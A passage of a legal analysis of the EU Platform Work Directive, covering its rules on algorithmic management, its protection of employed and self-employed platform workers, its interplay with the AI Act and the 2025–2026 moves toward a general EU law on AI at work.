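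A platform could also leave a worker's account open but offer her fewer orders. A recital defines restricting an account as any limit on someone's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. If courts apply this definition, a human would have to approve a sharp cut in her orders too. The platform could reply that distributing orders is ordinary work for an automated system, and the Directive's definition of such systems includes decisions on access to assignments. The text does not settle when offering a worker fewer orders becomes a restriction.

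### The charge of techno-determinism

De Stefano's most fundamental criticism was that the draft accepted algorithmic management as a natural result of technological progress. It regulated how platforms used these systems but did not address whether they should have them at all. He called this approach "techno-deterministic". For older technology, such as workplace cameras that can monitor performance, some European countries required employers to negotiate with workers' representatives and sometimes to obtain official authorisation. He did not name the countries, but cited a 2019 article by Aloisi and Gramano on surveillance at work. De Stefano thought it unreasonable to hold algorithmic systems to a lower standard when they can be far more invasive than a camera.

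The Directive addresses part of this criticism. Article 7 bans certain uses of data, so a platform cannot justify an emotion-tracking system by showing that it works well or that its workers agreed to it. Article 10(5) requires a human to make the most damaging decisions. The 2021 proposal contained no such rule, although the GDPR already restricted fully automated decisions, with exceptions. Under Article 8, platforms must also assess the data protection risks of their systems, ask workers and their representatives for their views, and give the representatives the assessment.

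A platform may still introduce any system that the law does not prohibit, without an agreement or a permit. Software may still set pay and distribute orders without a human decision each time. De Stefano's criticism on these points applies to the Directive almost as much as it did to the draft.

The comparison with cameras is imperfect because a workplace can operate without cameras, whereas a delivery platform needs software to distribute its orders. Requiring a permit for the software could amount to requiring one for the whole business. De Stefano's minimum demand, negotiation with workers' representatives, avoids this problem because the two sides could discuss how the system works without questioning whether the platform should use it.

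### The 2024 verdict and enforcement

In their 2024 Social Europe article, De Stefano and Aloisi called the chapter on algorithmic management the Directive's "most promising". They considered the data bans its breakthrough and thought the chapter could lead to more specific safeguards. They mainly regretted that it did not create full collective bargaining rights. Their assessment was much more favourable than De Stefano's 2022 criticism, and the improvements on discrimination and suspensions partly explain the change.

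They also described the chapter as uncontroversial. Veale and his co-authors considered the draft rules well written on the whole, but had expected fierce lobbying and resistance during the negotiations and later in enforcement. One weakness they identified was the standard that human reviewers should apply. The final text requires reviewers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, and those who oversee the systems must be able to override automated decisions. It does not specify how much weight a reviewer should give the software's recommendation. An employee who approves hundreds of suspensions a day may technically satisfy the rule requiring a human decision. The courier's best protection against this is probably the platform's duty to give written reasons, since a platform that only repeats her rating will struggle to show that anyone considered her case.

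Veale and colleagues also warned that organising and representing platform workers would be difficult. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a trade union guide, Wray (2026) points out that the right to an expert applies only to consultation, so representatives may have to interpret technical information on their own when they use their other rights. Wray wants governments to extend the right to the whole chapter on algorithmic management. Subcontracting creates another difficulty. If an intermediary employs the courier, the platform still runs the software and would have to review her suspension, although it has no contract with her.

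Wray also notes that the Directive does not define when a decision affects someone "significantly", a condition software must meet to count as an automated decision-making system. This omission matters more for the right to an explanation than for the data bans and the safety rules, which also cover automated decisions that affect workers in any manner. A platform could argue that a small change in the order of job offers is too minor to require an explanation.

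Enforcement is also split between different authorities. Aloisi, Potocka-Sionek and Ratti (2025), in *Straddling Two Horses*, describe the Directive as a unique combination of digital and social regulation that leaves several questions open. National data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on safety and consultation, each country sets its own penalties, which must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate. The maximum fine for illegally tracking couriers' moods is therefore the same throughout the EU, while the penalty for failing to consult their representatives depends on the country.

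## Who is protected: employees, the self-employed and workers outside platforms

Under Article 1 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), platform workers, meaning those who count as employees, get every right in the Directive. The wider category of persons performing platform work also includes the self-employed, who mainly get the rights that concern personal data.

This split follows from the EU treaties, which allow the EU to legislate only where an article permits it. The Directive relies on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 153 allows minimum standards for working conditions, and the Directive applies these standards only to people in an employment relationship. Article 16 allows rules to protect people whose personal data is processed, whatever their job. According to a recital in the Directive, the two aims are inseparable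 and neither is secondary.

An app needs a courier's personal data to manage her. It cannot assign her an order without her location or rank her without her ratings. Lawmakers could therefore use data protection law, under Article 16, to regulate much of her working life without first deciding whether she is an employee.

### What the self-employed get

| Right | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
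| Bans on certain uses of data (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| A chance to comment on the data protection assessment (Article 8) | Yes | Yes |
| Information about the systems, and portable ratings (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
| A human decision on suspensions (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review of decisions (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, except business users |
| Safety rules and the ban on undue pressure (Article 12) | Yes | No |
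| Consultation of representatives (Article 13) | Yes | No |
| Direct notice of planned systems where there are no representatives (Article 14) | Yes | No, but Article 9 requires notice of many changes |

A self-employed courier can now have her ratings sent to a competing platform free of charge, a right the unions had asked for. A platform also may not end her contract in retaliation for using her rights under the Directive. If she presents facts suggesting that it did, the platform must normally prove that it had another reason.

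Article 11(5) excludes "business users" from the right to an explanation, written reasons and a review. The term comes from a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediation services and covers people who use such services to sell to consumers in a professional capacity. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through an app might be a business user, while a data tagger whose clients are all companies probably is not. For business users, the 2019 regulation's own provisions on human review take precedence. The exclusion applies only to Article 11, so a human must still decide whether to suspend the cleaner's account, but she would have to rely on the 2019 regulation to find out why.

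### Collective rights

The 2021 proposal gave the self-employed individual rights to information and review but excluded them from consultation. De Stefano called this "a patent form of second-rate protection" in 2022. Article 16 TFEU does not distinguish between employees and the self-employed, so he saw no legal reason for the exclusion. He considered individual rights that apply only after a decision as inadequate for a self-employed courier as for an employed one.

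He also thought the Commission was contradicting itself. Alongside the proposal, it had published draft guidelines that accepted collective bargaining by self-employed people. The final guidelines, from September 2022, treat agreements on working conditions between platforms and the solo self-employed as outside the EU's ban on cartels. Self-employed couriers may therefore negotiate with a platform about its algorithm, but they cannot insist that it consult them.

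Article 15 of the Directive addresses part of his criticism. Representatives of the self-employed can obtain the data protection assessment, detailed information about the systems and the results of the platform's evaluations. They can also request a review on someone's behalf. But they may use these rights only to protect personal data, and such representatives exist only if national law provides for them. Article 15 does not give them the right to be consulted under Article 13, to use the expert whom larger platforms must pay for, or to take part in the evaluation itself, which Article 10 reserves for workers' representatives.

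The recitals justify the difference by describing safety and consultation rights as "specific to workers pursuant to Union law". That is how EU law has usually worked, but it does not explain why Article 16 could not support more protection for the self-employed. Article 8 already requires platforms to ask self-employed people and their representatives for their views on data protection risks, so a duty to listen to them is clearly possible. De Stefano's argument is strongest for tracking and ratings, which are plainly matters of personal data. A right to be heard on the fee per delivery is harder to justify as data protection. Article 16 could probably support consultation for the self-employed, but on fewer subjects than for employees.

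If a platform with both employed and self-employed couriers plans to rank them all by speed, it must consult the employees' representatives and assess the risk of accidents to employees. The self-employed couriers only receive notice, although they would benefit from any change the representatives win, because the same software ranks everyone. A platform with no employees has nobody to consult under Article 13, which gives platforms one more reason to fight the presumption of employment.

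### A "paradigm shift"

In their 2025 article, Countouris and De Stefano are much more positive about the Directive's coverage than De Stefano had been about the draft's. They argue that the Directive partly departs from the traditional division between employees and the self-employed by drawing on both labour law and data protection law. They call this a "paradigm shift" in EU social regulation, towards labour rights that depend on the personal work someone actually does rather than on their contract or status. They also discuss what this could mean for future international standards, particularly the ILO's.

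The article also identifies a possible tension between Article 4, on how to determine employment status, and Article 5, on the presumption of employment. Any such conflict would affect who counts as a platform worker, and therefore who gets the full set of rights.

The claim of a partial departure is easy to defend, because the Directive gives self-employed platform workers rights that self-employed people rarely have, such as making a company justify ending their contract and having a human take the decision. "Paradigm shift" is harder to accept, because the Directive has changed who can question an algorithm much more than who can claim the ordinary benefits of employment. Employment status still determines the most valuable rights, and a self-employed courier has no claim under the Directive to paid holiday, sick pay or protection from undue pressure. Lawmakers would not have needed a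 whole chapter on determining who is an employee if status had stopped mattering.

### Workers outside platforms

A warehouse employee may carry a scanner that times every item she picks, and software may use the results to recommend whom to dismiss. Although she is clearly an employee, the Directive does not protect her if her employer is not a digital labour platform.

De Stefano ended his 2022 article by calling for the rules on algorithmic management to cover all workers in the EU, whatever their status or sector. He thought few labour law measures were as "vital and legally reasonable" as this one. He also thought Gualmini's amendments on this point fitted the proposal's legal basis and impact assessment, but he left aside whether governments would accept them.

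The idea had support at the June 2022 event in the European Parliament, where Adam-Prassl also asked for a wider scope. Ana Carla Pereira, who worked for the employment commissioner, acknowledged that algorithms are also used outside platforms. According to Valmassoi, she said the Commission should take the demand as a political signal that further work was needed. The final Directive stayed limited to platforms.

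In their 2024 Social Europe article, De Stefano and Aloisi pointed out that the Directive might give platform workers, long among the least protected, stronger data protection rights than people in conventional jobs have. They suggested treating the Directive as a "pilot" for a broader law on technology at work.

The Directive's recitals defend the narrower scope. They describe platforms as a distinct way of organising services, in which automated systems are the standard method of managing people. Misclassification and similar problems also exist elsewhere, but the recitals call them "particularly acute and pressing" in platform work.

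These differences justify some of the rules better than others. A warehouse worker needs a private online channel to her colleagues less than a courier does, because she can meet them at work. But she has as much reason as a courier to want a human to decide on her dismissal, or to keep software from predicting whether she will join a strike. According to one recital, algorithms are also increasingly replacing managers in businesses generally. The recitals therefore give a good reason to start with platforms, but not to limit the rules to them.

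### The AI Act as a floor or a ceiling

De Stefano also wanted a wider scope because of weaknesses he saw in the draft Artificial Intelligence Act, which the EU was negotiating at the time. The Act is a regulation that sets conditions for selling and using AI systems and classifies some of those used in employment as high-risk. He and Wouters examined the draft in *AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation*, a study for the European Parliament published in May 2022. De Stefano later wrote that the draft's standards were "utterly inadequate" for managing workers, partly because they ignored the role of unions and employers' organisations.

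De Stefano feared that these low standards might also become the maximum level of protection. The draft Act aimed to let companies sell compliant AI systems throughout the EU. If a country required employers to reach an agreement with a union before installing such a system, a software company could argue that the country was obstructing its sale. He compared this risk to the "Laval Quartet", four rulings from 2007 and 2008 in which the Court of Justice limited industrial action and national labour rules in favour of companies' freedom to do business across borders.

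De Stefano argued that, for platform work, the Directive prevails over the AI Act under *lex specialis*, the principle that a more specific law prevails over a more general one. The Directive deals specifically with labour and expressly allows states to adopt more favourable rules. If the AI Act overrode those rules, it would implicitly cancel that permission. He thought this impossible to justify when the same lawmakers were adopting both texts in the same period.

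The argument is convincing for employees. It is a little weaker for the self-employed, because Article 26 of the Directive preserves national rules that are more favourable to "platform workers", a term that excludes the self-employed. A recital refers to the wider group that includes them. The argument does not help a warehouse worker outside platforms, since no specific law on algorithmic management applies to her. De Stefano therefore saw the AI Act as a reason to extend the Directive beyond platforms.

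Article 2(11) of the adopted AI Act removes most of the danger, because it allows labour rules that protect workers better, including outside platform work. De Stefano's *lex specialis* argument is therefore less necessary than it was in 2022. Courts may still have to decide how far Article 2(11) covers rules for the self-employed, and workers will benefit only in countries that adopt such rules.

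The larger problem now is that the AI Act requires little of employers. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, Pape (2026) notes that employers only have to inform workers before using a high-risk system and ensure human oversight. The companies that supply the systems have more obligations. Pape adds that the GDPR leaves room for interpretation on when employers may monitor their staff.

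### Towards a general law

Commission research supported De Stefano's point about gaps in legal protection. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive*, a study published by the Commission in March 2025 found that the GDPR addressed some risks of algorithmic management but left others. Another concern in the study was that the AI Act created no specific rights for workers. Later that year, a draft report in Parliament included the text of a possible directive, whose definition of algorithmic management covered systems that monitor or assess the solo self-employed.

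In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025), business groups asked MEPs to reject the proposed text, arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already formed a comprehensive framework. That claim is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's study, although companies are reasonably concerned about having to follow several overlapping laws.

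Parliament adopted its resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions (European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). It asked the Commission for a proposal after an impact assessment. Pape describes this as a call for a directive, but Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'* reports that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had the word "legislative" removed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought this ambiguity was unlikely to end the Commission's internal deadlock over binding rules.

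The European Commission replied on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). The Commission welcomed Parliament's aims but did not commit to legislation on AI at work. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* called the answer "real doublespeak".

Algorithmic management then became part of the preparations for the Quality Jobs Act, a broader initiative on working conditions. The Commission had first consulted 12 trade union and 22 employers' organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. A second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and included algorithmic management as one of five areas, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation said the plans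 were not ambitious enough and warned that the non-legislative measures the Commission often lists as options would not bring the change workers needed.

On 30 November 2026, two days before the transposition deadline, Aloisi and De Stefano asked the Commission to use the new act to extend the Directive's lessons to conventional employment (*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, 2026). They cited an October survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management. They argued that privacy law cannot deal with all the consequences of these systems, because a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts.

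Many of Aloisi and De Stefano's demands would give other workers what platform workers already have, such as risk assessments, human review and limits on surveillance. Employers would also stay responsible for software they buy from outside suppliers, as platforms do under the Directive. But Aloisi and De Stefano also want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of algorithmic management systems, which the Directive does not guarantee even to platform workers. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. The sample is small, and the experiment tested consultation, which the Directive already requires, rather than bargaining.

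It is also unclear whether a general law would include the self-employed. The Commission's July announcement referred to protecting "employees" from excessive monitoring. The European Parliament's resolution cites both Article 153 and Article 16 TFEU, the combination that allowed the Directive to cover self-employed couriers. If the Commission relied on Article 153 alone, the warehouse worker could gain protection, while a freelancer managed by similar software outside a platform would still be protected only by the GDPR and the AI Act.

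Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Parliament and the governments would then have to agree on a text, which took them almost three years for the Platform Work Directive.
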